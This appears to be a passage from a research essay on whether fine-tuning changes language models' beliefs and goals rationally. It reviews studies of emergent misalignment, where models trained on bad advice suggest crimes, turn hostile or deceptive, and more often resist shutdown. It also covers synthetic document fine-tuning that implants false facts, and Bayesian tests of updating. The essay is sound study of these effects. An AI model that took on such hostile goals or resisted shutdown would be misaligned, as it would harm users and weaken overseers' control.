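*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the code alone had not caused it. The two training sets contained nearly the same text but implied different intentions.

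Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field, they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong ones. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money fast, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

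Training on false statements about cars could have given the model only false beliefs about cars. But an aim such as "give harmful answers" also makes the training answers more likely, and it applies to far more than cars. As with agents A and B, the training examples alone do not determine which change occurs.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same effect without thousands of wrong answers to copy. Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, but the resulting models still became misaligned outside the training subject. Some wrote about playing a different character, such as a "bad boy", in their reasoning before answering. Wang and colleagues also found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they call a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original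 model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

Rates of misalignment vary greatly with the questions asked. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After training on wrong advice, over 40% of its answers were misaligned. Misalignment was most common on questions about safety and harm, but it also appeared on questions about the model's worldview and everyday relationships.

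A single rate also doesn't show which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of behaviour separately, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. They measured each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 10% to 28%, which is 18 of a possible 90 points, counts as 0.2. In six of the eight models, both factual errors and hostility to humans rose by 0.2 or more on average. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed.

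This is fairly direct evidence that one kind of training can change both beliefs and goals, but the wrong answers are hard to interpret. A model can answer wrongly because it has a false belief, has lost knowledge, or aims to mislead. Deception also rose in these models, and the most affected one, Ministral-3-14B, lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability. The behaviours also don't change in fixed proportions. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

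In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that both the misalignment and its reversal by further training were highly sensitive to superficial features of the data.

### Weird generalization

Harmless training data can also change a model's apparent picture of the world. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to behave as though it lived in the nineteenth century, even on questions unrelated to birds. They called such effects weird generalization. A speaker who naturally used those names would also have nineteenth-century beliefs, manners and values, so training that makes the model more like such a speaker changes all of them together.

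Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found many more examples of this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used automated search to find datasets of about 150 question-and-answer pairs that looked ordinary but trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to show a chosen behaviour. The eight target behaviours included speaking as if in the nineteenth century, preferring academia, acting distressed and resisting shutdown. Of 9,119 candidate datasets, 6,575 still increased the target behaviour when a stronger model judged the results. One of them contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

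The effects usually carried over to other models. About 72% of the datasets also raised the target behaviour in all five other models tested, and for the nineteenth-century persona the figure was 85%. That suggests the side effects depend largely on the data. Machine-learning researchers found these effects hard to predict. When they read samples from some of the datasets and named a behaviour the data would produce, they were right in 63% of trials, while guessing would have given 50%.

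Guessing would have done so well because most of the datasets changed more than one behaviour. Two-thirds of the datasets in the test with researchers increased resistance to shutdown, whatever their target was. Ye and colleagues believe that fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with prompts about shutdown, which the original model often answered with disclaimers or stock refusals. They don't attribute the increase to a new wish to survive. Many of the effects were also modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again.

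### Documents about how AI systems behave

Another test is to train a model on documents about AI systems, which describe how such systems act without giving the model examples of its own conduct. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied what the training text contained about AI. In some versions, about 1% of the text consisted of generated articles, stories and papers about AI systems acting well or badly in high-stakes situations. The models then chose between two actions in invented scenarios, such as designing a successor to serve its developers or one to preserve the model's own values.

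Models trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Accounts of badly behaved AI raised this to 51%, and accounts of well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. On scenarios for which no documents existed, accounts of well-behaved AI still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, but accounts of badly behaved AI had no effect. The models were then trained further as assistants and instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. After this, the model trained with accounts of well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

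But Tice and colleagues say their questions measure how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave. A model could answer them from its beliefs about AI assistants without having a corresponding goal. Tests closer to real use have given weaker results. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on the same documents about misaligned AI behaved worse in settings close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, training on documents about aligned AI and training on documents about misaligned AI gave similar results.

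Documents can also affect which goal a model learns from later examples when those examples fit more than one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents about the principles the models should follow, and then on examples of behaviour. In a toy case, one model trained on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by pro-American values, and another on documents that explained them by a concern for affordability. Both then learned the same cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first model took pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*.

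Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how far this control goes. Their models had to choose which ship to send on a trading run, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. One copy of GLM-4.5-Air trained on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another trained on text about dispatchers who seek profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. In later tests where the motives led to different choices, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

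Baines and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) favouring the opposite motive. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time. These few examples had changed the first model's conduct almost completely, but in conversation it still knew the charter about as well and still claimed to prefer rules to profit. So although a gradient step can change beliefs and goals together, it may change one much less than the other.

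### What keeps a change local

Emergent misalignment tends to be weaker on prompts further from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations that each test prompt produced in the original model and measured their distance from the average activations for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how evil its responses were. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, more distant prompts tended to get less evil responses, with an average rank correlation of −0.73.

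A gradient step on one input can also change the network's output on another, and this spillover depends on how much the gradients for the two inputs overlap. Within a single layer, the overlap is the similarity of the activations entering the layer multiplied by the similarity of the error signals coming back to it. A correction on one input therefore has little effect through that layer on inputs with unrelated activations. Similarity between the raw inputs is a poorer guide. The distance between them failed to predict spillover in the small models that Awasthi and colleagues tested.

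The format of the training data also matters. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Data formatted as code caused, on average, 52.5% less misalignment on ordinary questions than data formatted as advice or chat.

They also dispute the idea that fine-tuning switches on a single evil character. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the direction in the activations that separated misaligned from aligned behaviour was similar whether the model was trained on bad medical or bad financial advice (0.77, where 1 means identical). The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice even made it more misaligned.

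*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that fine-tuning on four unrelated subjects involved the same small set of persona-related directions, which existed before any fine-tuning. When researchers removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing them from the weight gradients instead left it at 26.6%. This may be because many other weight changes can still recreate the persona in the activations and lower the loss, whereas changing the persona no longer lowers the loss if the activations can't express it.

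Which weights fine-tuning can change may also matter. Of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, Qwen3.8-27B changed least, giving misaligned answers 13.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 13.7% after. They fine-tuned all the models with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. In 48 of this model's 64 layers, those additions did not change the part that carries information between words. They offer this as a possible explanation for the small change.

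Mixing in ordinary data is a simpler remedy. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations in a constant direction, even on random web text. Amplifying this shift in a model trained on false facts about baking made it answer unrelated requests with recipes. They think this happens because all the training examples share a subject, so the network can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. In the two-agent example, v is similar in that it affects every decision, and it receives the largest share of the correction, 57%.

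Ordinary text in the training mix penalises such a constant shift. When Minder and colleagues added one ordinary text for every ten documents about false facts, the shift became much weaker. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two models on three kinds of bad advice mixed with chat data, and only one of the six combinations became noticeably misaligned, at 18%. Mixing was less effective against the political shifts that Graham and colleagues studied. With equal amounts of ordinary data, the left-leaning economics model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original in all ten areas of opinion, while the right-leaning one differed in only two.

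In Llama 3.2 1B, mixing in one ordinary text for every ten false-fact documents was enough to remove the constant shift, but the model also learned the intended false facts less well.

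## When a change of belief counts as rational updating

The gradient step applied to agent A raised its credence that the coin was on the left from 0.10 to 0.13. The coin was on the left, so the belief became more accurate, but a head injury could also make a belief more accurate by luck. Whether a change of belief is rational depends on how it came about, and philosophers of probability have developed several tests for this.

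### Conditionalization and the averaging rule

The basic test is conditionalization. The conditional probability of a claim A given evidence E is P(A | E) = P(A and E)/P(E). An agent conditionalizes if, after learning E and nothing else, it adopts P(A | E) as its new credence in A.

Suppose an agent gives a claim a credence of 0.02, and a test of the claim comes out positive 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. The chance of a positive result is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116, and that result should raise the agent's credence to 0.018/0.116, or about 0.155. A negative result has a chance of 0.884 and should lower the credence to 0.002/0.884, or about 0.002.

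Before the test, the agent can average these two possible credences, weighting each by its chance. The average is 0.018 + 0.002 = 0.02, the credence it started with. Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, derives from conditionalization the general rule that an agent's present credence equals the expected value of its future credence. An agent that plans to conditionalize may expect to change its mind, but it can't expect to do so in a particular direction. If it already knows that next week's evidence will favour the claim, it should believe the claim more today.

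Conditionalizing can also improve an agent's expected results. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms discusses a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Under this theorem, an agent that will conditionalize and then choose the option with the highest expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. Suppose that acting on the claim gains 10 if the claim is true and loses 1 if it is false. At a credence of 0.02, acting has an expected value of −0.78, so the agent does nothing and gets 0. If it runs the test first and acts only on a positive result, its expected value is 0.018 × 10 − 0.098 × 1 = 0.082.

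### A foreseen change that is not learning

In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger rule, the reflection principle:

P(A | my future credence in A is r) = r.

For example, supposing that tomorrow morning I will be 70% confident of rain, I should be 70% confident of it now. The agent treats its future self as an expert. Reflection implies the averaging rule, but an agent can satisfy the rule and still violate reflection. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to insert into his brain a "mindworm" that will make him conditionalize on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. If the prisoner's credence is 0.5 and he runs the test above, a positive result will lower it to 0.1 and a negative one will raise it to 0.9. The average is still 0.5, so he satisfies the averaging rule. He violates reflection because, supposing that he will end up at 0.9, his credence now should be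 only 0.1, since he would get there through a negative result.

David Christensen (1991) raised the best-known kind of counterexample. Suppose someone expects to take a drug tomorrow that will make them confident that they can fly. Reflection would require them to be confident of this now, on the supposition that they will be confident of it tomorrow, which is absurd. The averaging rule has the same problem, because if the drug is certain to raise their credence to 0.99, the rule implies a credence of 0.99 today.

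van Fraassen (1995) answered critics whose examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disorder his judgement. Huttegger thinks such cases show what the principle is good for. He treats a violation as a symptom: an agent that violates reflection can't also think that it will form its future beliefs rationally. It doesn't follow that the agent should change its present beliefs to match. Ulysses should keep his and get the crew to tie him to the mast. Forgetting is also a defect in this sense, though an agent may sensibly accept some forgetting to avoid other costs.

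Van Fraassen originally supported reflection with a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that this argument works only under dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without them, an agent that conditionalizes but violates reflection faces no sure loss, while an agent with a different update rule still faces one. So conditionalization has firmer support as a requirement than reflection, which is more useful as a diagnostic.

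### Learning without a statement of the evidence

An agent can conditionalize only on a proposition, and may not have one. Someone who glimpses a chair in a dim room may become more confident that it is green without being able to state what they saw. Skyrms considers even less structured cases, such as having a sudden insight while thinking about a subject. He and Huttegger call this black-box learning, because only the credences before and after are available. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still holds, whatever else is true of the input, if the agent expects the change to satisfy a form of reflection.

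The black-box case applies to fine-tuning, since nobody can write down a proposition that a given change to billions of weights expresses. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) asks when a change of credence could in principle come from learning some proposition, including one that the agent has no way to express. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell answered this in 1982 for a single change considered alone. With finitely many possibilities, their condition is very weak, requiring only that the change not give a positive probability to anything that had a probability of zero. Even the change caused by Christensen's drug meets it, because a person's credence that they can fly would also go from 0.0001 to 0.99 if they learned something about 990,000 times as likely if they can fly as if they can't.

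Huttegger extends their result to the whole range of changes that might have happened, with a stricter condition that the prior must be a weighted average of the possible posteriors. The drug fails this condition because its only possible posterior is 0.99, while the prior is 0.0001. Huttegger treats the condition as necessary for rational learning but not sufficient. For example, the mindworm satisfies it when the prisoner starts at 0.5.

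### Rational and brute causes

The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew a related contrast in his work on how people acquire concepts. Japola-DesVergnes (2013) explains that in a rational-causal process, the experiences that lead to a concept also help to confirm a hypothesis about what the concept is. Someone who works out a new word's meaning from labelled examples would be doing this. In a brute-causal process, an experience produces the concept without supporting any hypothesis, much as a pill might. Fodor argued that people can acquire concepts only by non-rational processes. Deigan (2021) points out in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo* that Fodor did not count such processes as learning.

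If the cause is brute, Fodor has to explain why people usually get the concept of a doorknob from doorknobs rather than from something unrelated. Antony (2020), in *Not rational, but not brutely causal either*, answers by adding a third category, "intelligible-causal" processes.

Fine-tuning also fits awkwardly into Fodor's two categories. A model trained on documents about a bridge comes to say things about that bridge, so the result is related to the content of its cause, unlike the result of a knock on the head. But a cause can be related to a belief in this way without being evidence for it. Suppose a drug made people believe whatever film they watched next. After a film about flying, they would believe they could fly, even though the film was no evidence that they could.

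### Fine-tuning under these tests

Suppose a developer has decided to train a model to assert a claim whether or not it is true, and the training will raise the model's credence from 0.02 to 0.9. Only one result is possible, so the expected future credence is 0.9, not 0.02, and the averaging rule fails as in the drug case. The training also prepares the model poorly for a decision. With the stakes above, the trained model will always act on the claim, and acting on it has an expected value of −0.78 by the model's original credence.

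This holds even if the claim is true. The training then makes the model more accurate, but it would have made the model just as confident in a false one. Synthetic document fine-tuning works this way whenever the developer picks the claim first and then generates documents to support it.

Training on an honest sample of the world is different. Take a network with one weight w, which is its credence that a coin will land heads. After each toss x (1 for heads, 0 for tails), it takes a gradient step on the loss ½(x − w)²:

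new w = w + η(x − w).

Under the network's own prediction, the expected value of x is w, so the expected change, η(x − w), is zero for any learning rate η, and the step satisfies the averaging rule. With the right learning rate, the step also matches conditionalization exactly. For example, after n tosses, one more toss changes the prediction of Laplace's rule of succession by η(x − w) with η = 1/(n + 3).

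With the wrong learning rate, the step is irrational even though it satisfies the averaging rule. After 20 heads in 40 tosses, another head should barely change the credence of 0.5. With η = 0.5, a head raises it to 0.75 and a tail lowers it to 0.25. The average is still 0.5, but reflection fails, because a future credence of 0.75 would indicate only one more head, which justifies a credence barely above 0.5. If the trainer shows the network only heads, the expected value of x is 1, and the averaging rule fails as well.

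Whether the change is rational depends partly on where the data came from. If the developer would have generated the same documents whether or not the claim is true, they are not evidence for it, and a reader who knows this should keep its probability at 0.02. A reader who doesn't know this might reasonably think the documents fifty times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and raise the probability to about 0.5. The loss on the documents is the same wherever they came from. A network may have learned to take account of sources, but this would have to be tested experimentally.

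Hase and colleagues call a version of this the problem of missing context. A typical edit to a model pairs a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in", with a target, such as "London", and gives no indication of who says so or why. They also point out that developers may want a model to accept any edit, even one saying that the moon is made of cheese. A model that did so would violate the averaging rule whenever it could foresee an edit.

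Even when the source is clear, an observer needs to know the model's other beliefs before calling its response irrational. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about ravens. Suppose every raven seen so far has been black. If only one object in the world remains unobserved and it turns out to be a green apple, then all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unobserved, the apple is almost no evidence for that conclusion. Two agents with different beliefs about how many objects remain can therefore respond very differently to the same apple, and both can be rational.

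### Whether a goal can change for a reason

All these tests concern beliefs, which can be true or false. On the Humean view, named after David Hume, basic goals, which an agent doesn't have for the sake of something else, are neither. Someone who wants a pill only because they believe it cures headaches will stop wanting it if evidence convinces them that it doesn't. But their wish to be free of pain is not a claim about the world, so no evidence counts against it. Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason.

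If Hume was right, changing a basic goal is never rational updating, however carefully someone does it. Rational updating depends on how likely the evidence would be if a belief were true, and on his view a basic goal can't be true or false. When the gradient step cut the value agent A put on the coin from 2.00 to 1.33, A had learned nothing about coins that could have justified the cut.

Some apparent changes of goal are changes of belief. Suppose a model's only basic goal is to do what its developers intend. A training example is then evidence of what they intend. If the model starts to refuse certain requests, it may still have the same basic goal and a better idea of how to achieve it. An observer would have to know which of the model's goals are basic before ruling out that the change was rational.

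The opposing view is that reason can assess basic goals too. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He makes no factual mistake and knows that pain on a Tuesday will hurt just as much, but his preference still seems irrational. If he came to see that the day of the week is no reason to discount pain, he would apparently have changed a basic goal for a good reason. A Humean has to say either that he is only very unusual or that he must have some other desire that conflicts with this one, and neither answer is fully convincing.

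A more ambitious opponent would say that to want something is to believe that it is good, so evidence about what is good changes wants as well. David Lewis argued in "Desire as Belief" (1988) that the simplest version of this view conflicts with conditionalization. Suppose an agent's desire to do something equals its credence that doing it is good. The agent may or may not do the act, and the act may or may not be good. It gives each of these four combinations a credence of 1/4, so its desire is 1/2. It then learns that it will do the act or the act is good, or both. This rules out the case in which it doesn't do the act and the act isn't good, so its credence that the act is good rises to 2/3. But the act's desirability depends only on the cases in which the agent does it. The evidence ruled out none of those, so the desire should stay at 1/2. A defender can reply that desire should match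 the credence that the act is good *given that the agent does it*, which also stays at 1/2.

The Humean view is therefore contestable, but refuting it would not make fine-tuning rational. Parfit's man gives up his indifference to Tuesdays because he recognises a reason to, whereas gradient descent could remove or create that indifference, depending on the training examples.

### The case that training is Bayesian inference

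A mathematical objection threatens the contrast between fine-tuning and rational updating more directly. Some kinds of training have the same solution as Bayes' rule.

Zhang, Yang and Bergemann (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning*, compare the two in a simplified model based on linear regression. They treat learning from context as a Bayesian update of a prior that pre-training supplied. They treat fine-tuning as least squares with a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights. With one weight θ and one new observation y, fine-tuning minimises

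(y − θ)²/σ² + λ(θ − θ₀)²/s²,

where θ₀ is the pre-trained value, s² is the variance of the prior, σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If θ₀ is 20, y is 26 and both variances are 4, the minimum is at (26 + 20λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, this is 23, which is exactly the mean of the Bayesian posterior. Changing the weight has given the same answer as weighing the evidence.

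But other penalties give different results. With no penalty, the weight moves to 26, and with λ = 5 it moves only to 21. Zhang and colleagues also show that context can reduce errors only in the directions that pre-training covered, while fine-tuning can change every parameter. In a direction that pre-training didn't cover, the prior has no uncertainty for evidence to reduce, so conditionalization could never produce a change there.

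The argument extends to reinforcement learning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse a common recipe for fine-tuning language models. If a model simply maximises its expected reward, the optimum is to produce nothing but the highest-scoring text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, β × KL(π, π₀). The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the fine-tuned model's outputs y, and it measures how far the fine-tuned model π has moved from the original model π₀. The optimum is then

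π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where r(y) is the reward for output y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) in place of the likelihood.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof. Substituting π* into the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is greatest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π = π*.

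Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question with probability 0.1 and "no" otherwise, and the reward for "yes" is 3 higher than the reward for "no". With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of "yes" by e³, or about 20, from 1:9 to about 20:9, so the probability of "yes" rises to 0.69. A Bayesian with a credence of 0.1 in "yes" would make the same update after seeing evidence about 20 times as likely if the answer is "yes" as if it is "no".

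### What the reward is evidence of

The change does resemble an application of Bayes' rule, but that shows little, because Diaconis and Zabell proved that almost any single change of probabilities can be represented as conditioning on something. The averaging rule is a harder test. If the developer would have rewarded "yes" whatever the facts were, the model was certain to go from 0.1 to 0.69. Its expected later probability was then 0.69 rather than 0.1, which violates the rule.

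The size of the change also depends on β, which the developer picks. The same reward raises the probability only to 0.23 with β = 3, but to 0.98 with β = 0.5. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading, with the reward as the log likelihood, and notes that a strong penalty makes the update modest. But how strongly a test result supports a claim doesn't depend on a setting that the developer chooses.

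Korbak and colleagues state explicitly that the evidence here is the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward. In one of their examples, a dialogue system must never curse, so the target distribution gives every text with a curse word a probability of zero and scales up the probabilities of the rest. This is true conditionalization, but on the proposition that the text contains no curse word, and a model can satisfy that condition without changing any belief about the world. Similarly, 0.69 is primarily the probability that the model will write "yes".

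A reward can be evidence about the world if the developer sets it to β times the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. In the test example, a positive result is nine times as likely if the claim is true, and the logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. Suppose a trainer with β = 1 rewards "yes" by 2.2 more than "no" after a positive result and by 2.2 less after a negative one. Training to the optimum then moves the model's probability of "yes" from 0.02 to 0.155 after a positive result or to 0.002 after a negative one, just as conditionalization would. Ratings for politeness or agreeableness have no such connection to an answer's truth. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a learned reward is only a proxy for what people prefer, and that models can exploit its flaws.

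Their theorem also describes only the optimum, not how training approaches it. A network may be unable to represent the optimum exactly, and the theory doesn't yet explain some regularities in how reward rises during training.

Another reply to the Bayesian objection is that any inference belongs to the training system (the network, the data and the optimiser) rather than to the model's own reasoning. Huttegger discusses a similar idea of Skyrms's about a machine with two levels. The machine's probabilities change without conditionalization at the level its engineer can describe, but its machine code may produce those changes by conditionalization. An update that looks arbitrary at one level of description can therefore be rational at another.

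Training changes weights without any reasoning by the model, but that doesn't by itself make the resulting change of belief irrational. People learn rationally through physical changes in the brain that don't involve reasoning either. If the data aren't misleading, the penalty is right and the reward is a true log likelihood, a trained belief is as well supported as one the model worked out from its context, though ordinary fine-tuning doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

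Even an ideally trained belief can be harder to correct later than one based on context. If the test turns out to have been faulty, an agent with the result in its context can find it, discount it and go back to 0.02. An agent that took in the result through training may have a credence of 0.155 and no record of what led to it. People are often in the same position with beliefs whose sources they have forgotten.

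## Whether fine-tuning weighs its training data as evidence

During pre-training, a network could in principle learn to change its weights sensibly in response to later training data, much as it learns to use evidence in its context. Hase and colleagues doubt that language models learn this, because pre-training uses a fixed body of text and training on human ratings uses a fixed set of ratings. Neither requires the model to take in a new fact, drop an old one and adjust whatever depended on it. A few more steps of next-word prediction are therefore unlikely to trigger a procedure for revising beliefs.

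If a model can hold coherent beliefs at all, some setting of its weights should correspond to believing the new fact and having adjusted its other beliefs to fit. Gradient descent may not find that setting.

### A test against exact posteriors

To find out, Hase and colleagues wrote a program that generated simple sentences about entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts, so that they could calculate the right response to each new fact. Some properties depended on others, such as a person's likely occupation on where they studied. They trained a Transformer with 83 million weights from scratch on 204 million tokens of these sentences, until it had memorised over 90% of the 100,000 underlying facts.

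They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus. For simple facts, it counts sentences and adds one to each count, as in Laplace's rule of succession. For facts that depend on others, it averages:

p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school | person), summed over all schools.

Suppose 70% of one university's graduates are politicians, compared with 5% of everyone else. If the credence that someone studied there rises from 0.02 to 0.95, the credence that they are a politician should rise from about 0.06 to about 0.67.

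Hase and colleagues then compared the two models on 5,000 edits, each made by fine-tuning the Transformer on a single new fact. The Transformer learned the new facts perfectly, and its answers about other people and things hardly changed. But when an edit should have changed the answer to a related question about the same subject, the Transformer gave the new answer only 1% of the time. For example, one edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but didn't. After an edit, the Transformer did not even accept the sentence saying that the new fact "is true".

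The failure may be partly due to the model itself. Even before the edits, its probabilities for a sentence and its negation did not add up to 1, so it had no coherent set of beliefs to revise. Hase and colleagues say a larger model might do better.

Later work with a larger model and much more training data did produce beliefs that affected related tasks. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document fine-tuning to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The trained model used 450°F in code for a smart oven, and the belief also affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit, a method that alters selected weights to link a subject to a new fact, mostly failed such tests.

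Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. More varied documents hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its performance on indirect ones. This improvement is only partial evidence that the model drew conclusions for itself, because the documents described a detailed world in which the claim was true, including some of the claim's consequences.

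### Drawing conclusions in context and in training

A fairer comparison gives a model the same material in its context and through fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison using invented facts and, mostly, Gemini 1.5 Flash. One dataset described two groups of fictional celebrities. In the first group, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". In the second, both orders appeared, in separate examples. In the test, the model had to pick the name that matched a description from the first group.

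With the whole dataset in its context, the model scored close to 100%. After fine-tuning on the dataset, it scored close to zero, which is worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model always preferred names from the second group because it had learned in training that those names tend to follow descriptions, and it didn't use what it had read about Daphne Barrington.

The gap was smaller in a dataset about 110 categories of animals and objects, which used invented words in place of real ones. On this dataset, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversed facts. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this was because other facts in the dataset supported the same conclusions.

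They also closed most of the gap by putting the training data in a model's context, asking it to write out rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, and adding these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then often did better than one with the original data in its context. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model conclusions that it would not learn from fine-tuning on the original data alone, provided they are first written out and added to the training data.

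### Inferring what no document states

Fine-tuning does better when the conclusion helps to predict the training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and hidden cities identified only by labels such as "City 50337". Each hidden city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the known cities it was paired with, and no example named the hidden city or its country. When asked which city a label stood for, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also answer questions about the city's food.

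In another task, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that each showed one toss of a biased coin, then asked about the bias. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models were often wrong, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin. From this difference alone, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

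In these tasks, the training data are evidence of the city's identity, since the distances would have been different if City 50337 had been Tokyo instead of Paris. A model that already stores where Paris is can lower its loss on thousands of examples by treating the label as another name for Paris. Gradient descent then leads to the same conclusion as Bayesian reasoning. But the model would presumably have become just as confident that the city was Tokyo if someone had invented distances to fit Tokyo.

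Learning from context worked less well than fine-tuning on these tasks, and essentially failed on three of the five. However, the comparison was uneven, because the models had at most 200 examples in context, compared with up to 32,000 in training, and could not reason in writing before answering. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison using artificial languages with strict grammars. Fine-tuning was better on new strings like those in training, and the two methods were equal on strings of other kinds. So neither method always generalises better. Fine-tuning seems good at extracting a pattern from many examples, while context seems better for working out what a particular statement implies.

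What a model learned earlier can also affect how it responds to later training. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, but not on examples of their conversations. One chatbot, Axolotl, used words that begin with vowels. When they trained the model further on answers with more and more such words, it adopted the habit more strongly than a model that had never read the descriptions.

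In a separate test, GPT-4o was given sample answers in its context and asked its name. It could identify Pangolin, which always replies in German, but it became less likely to say "Axolotl" after seeing Axolotl's answers. At best, it was inconsistent in using earlier facts to explain new observations.

### Whether the source matters

A rational reader also considers where a document came from. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the source matters in fine-tuning by rewriting their documents in several ways. In one version every person and institution was real and well known, in another they were fictional but believable, and a third had no names or affiliations. The false beliefs took hold equally well in all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the beliefs somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

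They also had Claude correct one kind of flaw at a time in a set of poor documents, which were vague, contradicted the intended story in places and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent and restating the claim directly in them helped a lot, much more than making them more realistic.

The large number of documents makes this apparent indifference to evidence harder to judge. A reader might take 40,000 documents as independent reports, each only 1% more likely to exist if the claim is true. Together they would multiply the odds of the claim by 1.01 to the power of 40,000, or about 10¹⁷³, so the reader should be convinced even if every source is weak. The mistake would be treating the documents as independent, since the placeholders suggest that they all came from one generator.

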